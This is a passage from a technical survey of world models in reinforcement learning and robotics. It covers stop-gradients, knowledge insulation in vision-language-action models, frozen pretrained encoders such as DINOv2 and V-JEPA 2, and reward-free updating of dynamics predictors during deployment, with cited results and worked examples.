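The mask guarantees the first equation. The second part holds because the agent token reads from image tokens that the shared parameters $\theta$ have already processed. The gradient from the reward head's error runs back through those tokens and changes $\theta$, which the next forecast then uses. The mask blocks only the forward path from task to forecast. Keeping the reward gradient out of $\theta$ would take a stop-gradient, and Hafner and colleagues describe none here. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable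 and Preventable* (2026) reproduces Dreamer 4 with the same mask, and one variant explicitly sends gradients from the reward head back into the dynamics.

Reward gradients may also affect the shared parameters more than in earlier Dreamer agents. Dreamer 4 divides each loss by a running estimate of its typical size, so the image loss is no longer much larger than the reward loss, as it was in DreamerV2. The frozen encoder limits this effect, because reward can change how the model predicts latent states but not how the encoder computes them from images.

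In this phase, Hafner and colleagues use a uniform sample for half the video sequences and recordings of a player completing one of the tasks for the other half. They train imitation only on the successful half and apply the video loss only to the uniform half "to avoid optimistic generations", a problem that a stop-gradient wouldn't have helped with.

In the third phase, imagination training, the whole transformer is frozen. Only the policy and value heads train on imagined play, so reward cannot change the world model any further. Hafner and colleagues also tried updating the full transformer at this stage, which helped slightly but took more computation. They also had to keep applying the video, imitation and reward losses so that the network didn't lose those functions. The agent with the frozen transformer crafted an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%.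 It was the first agent to find a diamond after learning purely from recorded play.

*CausalDreamer*, which follows the Dreamer 4 design, partly blocks gradients in the agent phase. It stops those from the head that imitates actions, but treats the reward head as part of the world model.

### Knowledge insulation in robots

Some of the best evidence on stop-gradients comes from *vision-language-action models*, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. Such a model has a *backbone*, a large network pretrained on images and text from the web, to which engineers attach an *action expert*, a smaller network that produces smooth motor commands. These systems can be used to test whether gradients from a new module damage what a pretrained network has learned. They differ from a world model with a reward head in that the backbone predicts text and actions instead of the next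 latent state, and the action expert learns by imitating demonstrations instead of from reward.

Gradients from the action expert can severely damage the backbone. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that was told to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of trash instead. The robot ran on $\pi_0$, an earlier model from their company, Physical Intelligence, that lets these gradients flow freely into the backbone. In *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026) compare this to a tennis player whose backhand practice makes it harder to understand the trainer.

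Random starting weights are a likely cause. In the stain example, the encoder's gradient was the head's error multiplied by the head's weight $\omega$. A new head has large errors and arbitrary weights, so the first gradients it sends to the backbone are also large and arbitrary. DreamerV3 initializes the last layer of its reward and value heads to zero. Hafner and colleagues did this to prevent wild early reward estimates, but it also stops these heads from sending any gradient to the backbone at first.

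Driess and colleagues' remedy, *knowledge insulation*, puts the stop-gradient inside the attention mechanism, because that is the only place where the two networks meet. In attention, a token's *query* is compared with the *keys* of other tokens, and the matches decide how much of each token's *value* it receives. (This "value" is a vector of features and has nothing to do with expected reward.) With subscript $b$ for the backbone and $a$ for the action expert, and leaving out the mask, the action tokens compute

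$$\begin{bmatrix} P_{ab} & P_{aa} \end{bmatrix} = \operatorname{softmax}\begin{bmatrix} Q_a \operatorname{sg}(K_b)^\top & Q_a K_a^\top \end{bmatrix}$$

$$E_a = P_{ab}\operatorname{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa}V_a$$

The action expert can attend to everything in the backbone, but its gradients can't update the backbone. This requires a stop-gradient on both the backbone's keys and its values, because gradients would still flow back through whichever one lacked it. Backbone tokens also can't attend to action tokens. The design therefore combines Dreamer 4's one-way mask with the stop-gradient that Dreamer 4's second phase lacks.

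Another benefit is that changing the weight on the action expert's loss no longer improves one network at the other's expense, so Driess and colleagues set the weight to 1. Likewise, in a world model with blocked heads, $\lambda$ no longer determines what the encoder keeps.

Driess and colleagues call blocking the gradient from the action expert sensible "if and only if" the backbone also learns to predict actions directly. The backbone's web pretraining contained no robot data, and the robot's performance was 0% when they froze the backbone completely. They therefore train the backbone to predict the same actions as the action expert, but as a short sequence of discrete symbols. The insulated backbone still changes a great deal during training, but none of the change comes from the action expert.

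In tests on real robots, the full recipe beat every alternative on a task that involved opening a kitchen drawer and putting objects away in an unfamiliar room. The version without the stop-gradient had trouble following instructions. On clearing a table, $\pi_0$ needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance. A model that used only the discrete symbols followed instructions well but took twice as long to clear the table. The extra training objective adds about 20% to the computation in each training step, but the faster learning more than offsets this.

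Some of these results partly reflect training choices other than the stop-gradient. *FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans et al., 2026) attributes the 7.5-fold speed-up over $\pi_0$ to insulation, but $\pi_0$ also lacked the discrete action symbols. The model trained only on those symbols learned just as quickly, so the symbols probably explain most of the gain. The stop-gradient also makes less difference to language following when the training mix includes ordinary web images and text, because this data keeps training the backbone's old skills. With that mix, the version without a stop-gradient could also follow instructions well.

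Benchmark results were more modest. On DROID, which tests a real robot arm on tabletop tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and $\pi_0$ scored 0.49 ± 0.09. On LIBERO, which uses simulated tasks, the insulated model set records in two categories but scored only 85.8% on the long tasks, where a competitor scored 94.5%. Small differences on such benchmarks deserve little weight. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews evidence that some models with near-perfect scores fail after small changes to the scene.

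Choghari and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they compared otherwise matched training runs with and without insulation on six two-armed tasks. Insulation raised the average score from 59.1 to 67.1, and from 67.6 to 72.6 when the model also learned to name its next subtask. But in the runs without subtask training, it lowered the score on an unfamiliar task with a saucer from 58 to 33. Other groups have still adopted the method. *LabVLA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for simulated laboratory robots, first training the backbone on discrete actions and then attaching the action expert behind a stop-gradient.

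### What the block costs

A head behind a stop-gradient can use only what is already in the latent state, so training it for longer won't recover information lost in training the model to predict. Small objects are the most likely to be missing because they cover few pixels and so contribute little to the reconstruction loss.

DreamerV2 matched or beat the competing agents on most Atari games but did poorly on Video Pinball. Hafner and colleagues suspect this is because the ball occupies a single pixel in the frame, which the agent shrinks to 64 by 64. *FOCUS*, a study of world models for robot arms, found a similar problem with Dreamer. Small objects with little contrast against the background came out blurry, because reproducing them accurately barely reduced the error.

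The DreamerV2 agent that struggled with Video Pinball had reward gradients on, so its failure is not evidence that they should stay on. The loss function may explain why they didn't help. For both pixels and reward, the loss is half the squared error. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, missing the ball entirely adds 0.5 to the loss on every frame. Missing a one-point reward also adds 0.5, but only on frames where a reward arrives. At the default weight, then, reward prediction does little more to make the model represent the ball. DreamerV3 later scored 940,631 on the game, against 17,668 for a professional player, while still learning mainly from reconstruction. However, it differed from DreamerV2 in too many ways to show which changes mattered.

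Increasing the reward weight can help, as it did in the robot-arm experiments with HarmonyDream, but blocking reward gradients rules this out. The supervision-rank result suggests that, for a robot with one simple reward, blocking them may leave only about one quantity out of the latent state. Even that omission could matter a lot if the missing quantity is whether the mug is clean.

The world model can still learn information that the heads need but prediction doesn't require, without receiving reward gradients. *FOCUS* gives objects their own part of the latent state, which let it reconstruct small objects accurately. Knowledge insulation suggests the more general approach of adding the missing information as a prediction target. For example, a robot that has to treat heavy mugs differently could learn to predict the force on its gripper, which would teach the encoder about weight without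 using reward.

Another solution is to estimate value with a separate network that reads the camera images directly. This network can learn about stains without changing the world model. However, imagined steps consist of latent states, so the network can't score them unless the agent also generates realistic images. A head that reads the latent state through a stop-gradient has to keep adapting as further learning changes that state.

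### What it leaves open

A stop-gradient does nothing about the other four routes: the choice of data, the sample weights, task labels and checkpoint selection.

Even with a stop-gradient in place, reward can leak into the world model's updates through gradient clipping. Many programs limit the length of the combined gradient to prevent sudden jumps. Suppose the world model's gradient has length 3, the reward head's has length 4, and the limit is 1. The combined length is 5, so the program divides both gradients by 5, and the world model's step has length 0.6. If the reward had been unsurprising, the head's gradient would have been close to zero and the world model's step would have had length close to 1. The surprising reward therefore shrinks the world model's update by about 40%, much as a lower sample weight would. DreamerV3 avoids this by limiting the gradient of each weight matrix separately.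 To check for such leaks, an engineer can repeat an update on the same batch with the rewards shuffled. Both runs should produce the same encoder and dynamics predictor.

Robots that learn on the job show that much of reward's influence can get past a working stop-gradient. In $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a Physical Intelligence model on its own attempts at folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The model keeps knowledge insulation, which stops the action expert's gradients from reaching the backbone, and its value function is a separate network that sends no gradients there either.

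Reward still reaches the backbone through the training examples. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and the value network then estimates whether each action was better than expected. The training program adds this estimate to the model's text input, as "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", just before the actions that the backbone learns to predict. At run time, the robot gets the positive label and imitates its better attempts. Earlier rewards have also shaped the policy that produces the attempts.

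This is a sensible way to train a policy, but a world model with the same label would learn to predict what happens when things go well, and a planner needs to avoid that optimism. Amin and colleagues also restart each round of training from the original pretrained model because they found that this prevents drift. Reward's effects on the parameters therefore don't build up from round to round, though the reward-driven experience keeps growing.

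The company's next model, $\pi_{0.7}$ (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), keeps the stop-gradient and trains on an even wider mix of data, including failures and recordings of robots trained with reinforcement learning. Labels in the input give the speed of each episode, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and any mistakes.

$\pi_{0.7}$ also uses a separate image generator, which Ai and colleagues call a lightweight world model. It takes the current view, a subtask such as "open the fridge door" and the quality labels, and generates an image of how the scene should look when the subtask is done. No gradient from the action expert can reach this network, but its images can still depend on the outcome quality specified in the labels. Because the network takes no motor commands as input, its images can give the robot a goal but can't predict whether a clumsy pull on the handle will fail.

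## Freezing the encoder

A stop-gradient under the heads leaves the encoder free to change, because the prediction loss still trains it. A year of collecting mugs can therefore still reshape the kitchen robot's encoder through the data, even with reward gradients blocked. Freezing prevents this by leaving the encoder out of every update. If $\phi_0$ stands for its parameters at the end of pretraining, then after any number $k$ of later updates

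$$\phi_k = \phi_0$$

A frozen encoder always produces the same features for the same input. Neither reward nor new data can change them, so the encoder can't forget what it has learned. Freezing also rules out collapse, because the predictor's targets come from a network that no longer trains.

Reward can still affect the dynamics predictor by every route described earlier, including gradients if nothing blocks them. *LaLa-World* (2026) notes that the best frozen encoder for planning varies by domain, so if engineers choose the encoder by return, reward can also influence which one the robot gets.

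An encoder's features can change even when its weights are frozen. In *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Xue and colleagues (2022) froze an encoder's weights but let its normalization layers keep updating their running averages of the incoming data. This helped their agents in unfamiliar scenes, but the same image could produce different features later. An engineer can check for this by storing a few hundred images and testing whether the encoder's output for them changes over time.

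### DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built a world model on DINOv2, an image encoder that learned from 142 million images without labels. DINOv2 divides each image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and describes every patch with 384 numbers. The encoder stays frozen throughout. Only a predictor of about 19 million parameters trains on the robot's data, by minimising

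$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \big\| p_\theta(z_{t-H:t},\, a_{t-H:t}) - z_{t+1} \big\|^2$$

where $H$ sets how many past steps the predictor receives. There is no reward head. The user supplies a picture of the desired outcome, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted final state $\hat z_T$ is close to the features $z_g$ of that picture. It samples many action sequences, keeps those with the smallest $\|\hat z_T - z_g\|^2$, samples new ones near them, and repeats.

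Zhou and colleagues compared this with two familiar agents, which they also trained on recorded data without reward. The tasks were to steer a ball through a maze, go through a door in a wall, move a two-jointed arm into a given pose, and push a T-shaped block into position. The table gives success rates over 50 trials per task.

| World model | Maze | Wall | Arm | T-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
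| DINO-WM | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without reward to shape its latent states, TD-MPC2 learned nothing useful in these experiments. DINO-WM avoids this problem by taking its features from a frozen, pretrained encoder. Its success rate was 0.82 with walls and doors in new positions, but 0.34 with new block shapes. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower score to training on only four shapes, which would mean the predictor failed rather than the encoder. The T-block data came from noisy replays of expert demonstrations, so although no reward entered the model's gradients on that task, its data was not fully reward-agnostic.

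V-JEPA 2-AC applies the same idea to real robots. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, by hiding parts of each clip and predicting their features. They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm. The recordings included failures and successes, and the training used no labels for reward, task or outcome.

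Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. Octo, a robot policy finetuned on the same dataset, succeeded in 15% and 10%. The researchers helped V-JEPA 2-AC by giving it pictures of the intermediate steps and trying camera positions by hand until one worked. It was also slow, taking 16 seconds to plan each action.

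Both systems avoid reward by measuring the distance to a goal image. This suits a task like "put this cup there", but no single image can describe "keep the counter clear all year without breaking anything". The second task needs a reward head and probably a value head, and researchers agree less about how well frozen features support those.

### The dispute over pretrained features

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put a range of published encoders, all frozen, into DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. The encoders included DINOv2 and CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. A single trainable linear layer connected the frozen features to the rest of the agent. The ten tasks covered simulated body control, robot manipulation and navigation. The agents trained on 80%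 of the variations in properties such as colour, size and position, with the other 20% held out for testing.

The pretrained encoders didn't speed up learning. Encoders trained from scratch with the agent were usually at least as data-efficient, and they did best on the held-out variations. Schneider and colleagues looked for the reason in a pendulum swing-up task. World models with frozen features predicted the dynamics about as well as the others but predicted reward less accurately. Across the encoders, performance correlated much more strongly with reward error ($r=-0.66$) than with dynamics error ($r=-0.22$, not significant). The encoders trained from scratch also separated high-reward states from low-reward ones more cleanly. This suggests that frozen features can be good enough for predicting the dynamics and still make reward hard to learn.

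Jones, Zhou and Pattinson tested harder changes in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (September 2025). They gave DreamerV3 either its usual encoder, DINOv2 or CLIP, and trained three copies of each agent. In one environment, a robot arm picked up household objects. The mild test used new objects in new positions, and the hard test also changed the table from light wood to dark. In the other, a car trained in clear weather had to drive through fog, rain and darkness.

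On the mild test, Jones and colleagues found the ordinary encoder ahead, as Schneider and colleagues had. On the dark table, the ordinary encoder's return fell by 106%, which made it worse than acting at random, and the arm tended to turn its camera away from the table. In the car, the ordinary encoder lost 79% of its return in the weaker weather changes and 87% in the stronger ones, while frozen DINOv2 lost 6% and 33%. Learning speed again did not differ significantly.

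Jones and colleagues also tried finetuning the pretrained encoders, either completely or only in the last quarter of their layers. Complete finetuning helped in familiar conditions, but the benefits of pretraining disappeared under the strongest changes. Partial finetuning gave the highest return under the hardest change in three of the four combinations of encoder and environment; the exception was DINOv2 in the car, which did better frozen. On the dark table, partly finetuned DINOv2 lost 28%, the smallest drop of any agent.

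Partial finetuning lets DreamerV3's reward loss update the last quarter of the layers, which is a drawback for a reward-agnostic design. Finetuning those layers on prediction alone would avoid this, but Jones and colleagues didn't test it.

The newest evidence also favours frozen features under large changes. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) trained agents to find an object in a simulated house, then changed the house's appearance without moving any walls or furniture. Each column in the table adds to the changes in the previous one. PPO is a common method that learns a policy without a world model, and MAE is an encoder pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images.

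| Agent | Training house | New surfaces, light and sky | New-looking objects | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, learned encoder | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| TD-MPC2, frozen DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| PPO, learned encoder | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| PPO, frozen DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| PPO, frozen MAE | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Freezing an encoder is not enough by itself, since frozen MAE did no better than learning from scratch. The two TD-MPC2 agents differed in image resolution and in how many frames they received, so the comparison between them isn't fully controlled.

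The results probably differ because of what varied during training. Schneider and colleagues trained their agents with many colours, so an encoder trained from scratch could learn to ignore colour. Jones and colleagues trained their arm with only one table, so training gave its encoder no signal to ignore the wood. The best evidence for this explanation is that Jones and colleagues got both results in the same environment by changing only the table.

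Srivastava and colleagues suggest two further explanations, which they didn't test. Schneider and colleagues' scenes may have looked too unlike the images they used, and a single linear layer may have been too weak a connection. The linear layer is unlikely to be the main cause, because Jones and colleagues also used DreamerV3's simple projection layer, and Schneider and colleagues found that extra layers made a negligible difference.

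The advantage of frozen features seems to come from broad pretraining, not from the absence of reward. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) compares encoders that received no reward. When the background changed, performance fell by 29.4% on average with an encoder trained from scratch, but rose by 3.1% with a small encoder trained on top of DINOv2 features.

In familiar scenes, an encoder trained on the task may still be better than a frozen one, even when it is trained without reward. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trained an encoder together with the dynamics and a policy that imitates recorded actions. On a simulated puzzle task, this system reached its goal in 80.7% of trials, compared with 44.0% for a policy trained on frozen DINOv2 features. The DINOv2 policy had no world model to plan with, so the encoder may explain only part of the gap.

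### Two situations, one latent state

A frozen encoder may fail to distinguish two situations that call for different actions. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that a world model like theirs is limited by the information in its features.

Suppose the household buys a travel cup with a small latch on its lid. If the latch is shut, the robot can lift the cup by the lid and earn one point. If it is open, the lid comes off and the robot earns nothing. The latch is visible in the image, but the frozen encoder never learned to represent latches, so it gives both cups the same latent state:

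$$f(o_{\text{shut}}) = f(o_{\text{open}}) = z$$

Any network $g$ that takes only this latent state and an action as input then gives the same output for both cups, because $g(f(o_{\text{shut}}),a) = g(f(o_{\text{open}}),a)$. This holds for the dynamics predictor, the reward head, the value head and the policy, regardless of their size or how long they train.

If the latch is shut 70% of the time, the best forecast for lifting by the lid is a 0.7 chance of success for both cups. The average squared error is then

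$$0.7\,(1-0.7)^2 + 0.3\,(0-0.7)^2 = 0.21$$

More lifts won't reduce it. The robot could also lift a cup by its body, which is slower but always earns 0.6 points. Because it can't tell shut cups from open ones, it lifts every cup by the lid and averages 0.7 points. If it could tell them apart, it would lift the shut ones by the lid and the open ones by the body, averaging $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.88$ points.

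Merged states also give reward a way into the forecasts. In general, the predictor learns

$$\hat p(s' \mid z,a) = \sum_{o:\,f(o)=z} d(o \mid z,a)\; p(s' \mid o,a)$$

where $d(o \mid z,a)$ is the share of each situation among the training examples with that latent state and action. Physics fixes $p$, but the policy influences $d$. A second robot that earns points for closing latches might see the latch shut 95% of the time, so its model would forecast a 95% chance of success for the same cup. The two robots have identical frozen encoders and no reward gradients, yet their forecasts differ because of their rewards. Freezing keeps reward out of the features, but it can't make the predictions reward-agnostic if the features leave out something that matters.

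The dynamics predictor can't learn to tell the cups apart in deployment unless it has another source of information. A force sensor in the gripper might help, and so might an earlier frame if the lid wobbled in a way the encoder represents. Otherwise, engineers have to unfreeze part of the encoder or add a small new one beside it. They could train either on prediction alone, since encoding the latch would improve the predictions.

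Large encoders usually give different images different features, but the difference is often too faint for the layers above to use. When Zhou and colleagues replaced DINOv2's grid of patches with its single summary vector, success at pushing the T-block fell from 0.90 to 0.44. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on a simulated walker, features from the second of the encoder's four main blocks gave a return of 884, while features from the last block gave 306, probably because the later blocks discard fine detail about edges and position. In both cases, the networks above the encoder were trained on the task but still couldn't compensate for the missing detail.

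The same kind of merging makes frozen features robust. If an encoder gives a repainted kitchen nearly the same features as the old one, the robot doesn't have to relearn the kitchen. But the robot needs the distinction if the paint is wet and it is about to lean on the wall. Broad pretraining makes the encoder more likely to keep useful distinctions, but can't guarantee this for every future job.

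### The case against staged training

In the McGill University doctoral thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) criticises learning a representation, fixing it, and only then pursuing reward. Zhao argues that this approach assumes the situations met during exploration resemble those that later earn reward, and therefore generalises poorly to new situations. Zhao also expects the learned features to be poor for estimating value, because no value signal shaped them, and prefers agents that learn everything together.

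The first objection holds for encoders that learn only from the agent's own environment. When Schneider and colleagues pretrained encoders on images from the task itself and then froze them, these encoders did worse than learning from scratch. The objection is much weaker for encoders with broad pretraining. The agents that learned everything together failed on the dark table and lost the most performance in the fog, while frozen DINOv2 did far better.

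The reward errors that Schneider and colleagues report give some support to the objection about value. But TD-MPC2 succeeded in 99% of trials in the training house whether its encoder was frozen or learned, so DINOv2's features must contain most of what its value head needed there. This doesn't show that a completely reward-free latent state would do as well, because TD-MPC2 passes the frozen features through a few trainable layers that the reward and value losses shape. A strict design would put a stop-gradient above these layers and train them on prediction alone. None of these experiments tried that with a value head.

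Zhao also argues that an agent that learns everything together can adapt better when its task changes. The experiments on changed appearances don't address this, because the agents stopped learning before the tests began. A learned encoder that failed in the repainted house might have recovered after a week of further training there. It could also have learned to recognise a latch, which a frozen encoder can't do.

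## Updating the dynamics in deployment without a reward signal

Between freezing the whole world model and training all of it, there is the option of freezing the encoder and reward head and updating only the dynamics predictor. The predictor trains on prediction error alone, so nobody has to score the robot's work. The robot can still learn, for example, that new mugs are heavier than the old ones.

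Freezing the reward head makes sense while the task stays the same. A heavier mug changes what happens when the gripper lifts, but a mug in the rack still earns one point. But the head learned to predict reward from one particular set of latent states. If further training changes how the latent states represent a racked mug, the head will predict the wrong reward, and there is no true reward to correct it.

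### One update of JEPA-TTT

JEPA-TTT, the system from Zhang and colleagues, still planned effectively after they altered the dynamics. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the latent state of the next image instead of its pixels. TTT stands for test-time training, which means learning while in use.

Before deployment, Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder and a predictor without reward on 3,000 episodes per task. They then froze the encoder, so that reward could not affect it, and fitted a reward head to its latent states using scores recorded under the original dynamics.

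In deployment, the agent repeats five steps:

1. The encoder turns the current image into a latent state of 192 numbers.
2. The planner searches for actions in the same way as DINO-WM's, except that the reward head scores the forecasts. It tries 256 action sequences per round and keeps the best 32, for six rounds.
3. The agent carries out the first five actions of the winning plan.
4. The frozen encoder turns the new image into a latent state, which becomes a training target.
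5. If enough new experience has come in, the predictor takes one gradient step.

The score of a plan is the discounted sum of the rewards that the fixed head $R$ assigns to the forecasts, over five blocks of five actions:

$$\hat J = \sum_{h=1}^{5} \gamma^h R(\hat z_{k+h}), \qquad \gamma = 0.99$$

The predictor trains on the squared error between its forecasts and the encoder's output:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|B|\,C\,d} \sum_{w \in B} \sum_{j=1}^{C} \big\| \hat z_{w,j}(\theta) - \operatorname{sg}(z_{w,j}) \big\|^2$$

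Here $w$ is a short window of experience from the batch $B$, $C = 3$ is the number of forecasts per window, and $d = 192$ is the size of the latent state. Reward doesn't appear in the loss.

The predictor works in jumps of five actions. A simple scheme takes images 0, 5, 10 and 15 as one window, then 5, 10, 15 and 20, and skips the images in between. *Dense replay* also uses 1, 6, 11 and 16, and so on, which gives about five times as many windows from the same episode. All the windows go into a growing buffer, and each batch is a uniform random sample from it. Using the simple windows once gave an average best score of 0.497, and repeating them to allow more updates raised it to 0.625. Dense windows gave 0.671 in chronological order and 0.678 with random replay, so the random sampling mattered little.

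JEPA-TTT carries its predictor, buffer and optimizer state from each episode to the next. In a matched comparison, an agent that kept its updated predictor reached 0.729, while one that reset to the pretrained predictor after every episode reached 0.289.

This design blocks most of the routes by which reward can reach a world model. The update has no reward gradient, the sampling doesn't depend on reward, and the predictor receives no task label. Zhang and colleagues also chose the pretraining checkpoint in advance. The remaining route is the choice of data, which the reward-seeking planner still controls.

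### Planning after the dynamics change

The tests covered eight changes in dynamics, two in each of four simulated environments. One change made a pusher move at right angles to its commands. Another made a robot arm receive its commands one step late and on the wrong axes. Each deployment lasted 500 episodes under a single change.

By the end, the error of the predictor's multi-step forecasts had fallen by 83% on average, with a range of 45% to 99%. The best planning score was 153% above the frozen model's. This score is the highest of ten evaluations during deployment, so it overstates the performance of any method whose score fluctuates. Averaged over the whole deployment, the improvement was 113%. On six of the eight changes, the best score came within 0.08 of the score of a model trained from scratch on 3,000 episodes in the changed environment. On the other two, both changes to a jointed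 arm, the best scores were 0.758 and 0.688, against 0.999 for the model trained from scratch.

Zhang and colleagues also ran PPO, which has no world model, with the true reward throughout its 500 episodes, and it reached only 0.307. An agent can evidently learn much more from a few hundred episodes when every image is a training target. But the comparison doesn't show that true rewards are of little use, since the two agents differ in almost everything else. PPO also needs a lot of experience, and these policies had trained for more than a million steps each on the original tasks. A fairer test would give true rewards to an agent with a world model.

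A fixed reward head keeps any errors it has when deployment begins. In the block-pushing task, only 114 of the 90,300 frames used to check the head had a score of 0.5 or more, and the head underestimated scores in that range. Practice in deployment can't correct this, because the agent never receives the true scores for its successes.

Updating can also slightly reduce performance when the dynamics haven't changed. After 500 episodes under the original dynamics, the jointed arm's best score fell from 0.9995 to 0.952, though the average over the four tasks barely changed.

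### When the reward head reads a moving state

*Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* tested nearly the same idea with DreamerV3 in simulation and got a much less stable result. The agents first trained for 20 million steps while gravity, friction and other physical properties varied at random. After that, a rover's front right wheel locked, a spacecraft lost three of its twelve thrusters, and the screwdriver on a robot arm bent by 15 degrees. Each agent had 60 minutes to adapt, during which it updated its dynamics model and retrained its policy on imagined experience while its encoder and reward head stayed frozen.

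Without adaptation, the old policies failed at all three tasks. The reward-free agents recovered quickly, but their performance then became erratic and declined, most of all with the thrusters and the screwdriver. In every task they performed worse than an adaptive agent that received the true rewards, and that agent nearly matched one retrained from scratch.

The researchers think that the latent states probably drifted away from the ones the reward head had learned to read. DreamerV3's equations show how this could happen:

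$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z \mid h_t, o_t), \qquad \hat r_t \sim p(r \mid h_t, z_t)$$

The updates change $f_\theta$, which computes the memory $h_t$. The encoder $q$ and the reward head $p$ keep their old weights, but both take $h_t$ as input, so the same sensor reading can produce a different latent state after an update.

A small example shows how a correct forecast can come with a wrong reward. Let $x$ be the size of a push command. The memory stores $h = wx$, the predictor forecasts that the mug will move by $\hat z = vh$, and the reward is the distance the mug moves. Both weights start at 1, so the reward head can simply learn to output $h$. Then the motor wears out and the mug moves only $0.64x$. Gradient descent on the prediction error changes both weights equally, and they settle at 0.8:

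$$\hat z = 0.8 \times 0.8\,x = 0.64\,x, \qquad \hat r = h = 0.8\,x$$

The forecast is now exactly right, but the reward estimate is 25% too high. A head that had learned to read $\hat z$ would have estimated the reward correctly, because training fits $\hat z$ to what actually happened, whereas nothing constrains $h$ in the same way. A uniform error of 25% wouldn't change which plan looks best, but a real memory contains many numbers, and if they shift by different amounts, the ranking of plans can change.

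JEPA-TTT is less exposed to this problem. Its encoder takes only the current image, its reward head was trained on the encoder's output, and its loss pulls every forecast towards that same kind of output. The head can still predict the wrong reward from an inaccurate forecast, but further training doesn't change the encoder output that an accurate forecast would match.

*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence, from physical robots. The researchers trained a world model in simulation, then froze everything except the dynamics. With 15 to 30 minutes of real experience, their robots improved at inserting a peg, screwing in a table leg, and walking over foam and a slippery slope, typically scoring about twice as high as robots using any competing method. When the researchers also unfroze the encoder, performance collapsed completely, which they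 attribute to the frozen heads receiving latent states unlike those the heads had trained on.

The encoder in those experiments had learned partly by predicting reward and value, so its latent states were not reward-agnostic to begin with. Freezing an encoder preserves any influence reward has already had on it.

Levy and colleagues also froze a value head, which is riskier than freezing a reward head because value depends on the dynamics. If the gripper weakens, a mug far from the rack is worth less than before, although racking it still earns one point. They argue that the planner only needs the head to rank states correctly, but acknowledge that a frozen value function can limit how far the robot improves. JEPA-TTT has no value head, so its planner looks only 25 actions ahead.

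The researchers did not measure drift, so it may not fully explain the space robots' decline. In *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*, Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that finetuning a model's dynamics on 40,000 recorded decisions eventually led to overfitting and declining performance. That model's targets could not drift, because its encoder was frozen and took only the current observation.

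Heavy policy training is another possible cause. The space robots made 2,048 policy updates for every step of experience, which gives a policy many chances to exploit errors in a fixed reward head. JEPA-TTT trains no policy, and for tasks with 50-step episodes, its schedule works out to only roughly 250 gradient steps on the predictor over the entire deployment.

Still, the space robots with true rewards did well with equally little experience, and overfitted dynamics should have hurt them too. A problem with the reward estimates, whether from drift or exploitation, is therefore the more likely cause.

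Lanier and colleagues avoided the decay by freezing the original dynamics as well and training a small network $\delta$ to correct them. Their latent states are sets of categories, so the correction adds to the scores that determine each category's probability:

$$\hat p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(f(z_t, a_t) + \delta(z_t, a_t)\big)$$

Performance held up through 3 million updates. Using about 17 minutes of recorded driving, the method also taught a small wheeled robot to follow a lane after the researchers reversed its controls. Lanier and colleagues suspect that such a simple correction can capture only simple changes in the dynamics. The space-robot researchers propose adding a similar module, usually called an *adapter*, as their next step.

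### Temporary updates and added modules

Another way to limit drift is to discard the updates. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) takes one gradient step on the five most recent transitions each time it replans, then returns to the pretrained model at the start of the next episode.

AdaJEPA has no reward head and plans towards a goal image, as DINO-WM does. This lets it update the last layer of its encoder as well as the end of its predictor, because the updated encoder can re-encode the goal image. Engineers could similarly keep the original labelled images and refit a reward head after each update, but none of these studies tried it.

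Updating part of the encoder helps when the environment's appearance changes. Wang and colleagues report clear gains under blur, noise and dim light, but smaller gains when the block or the goal marker turned red. In unfamiliar mazes, success rose from 53.3% to 66.0% when they updated the last block of the predictor, and to 78.7% when they updated the first block instead. Changes in mass and damping barely reduced the frozen model's performance, and updating improved it by at most 6 points.

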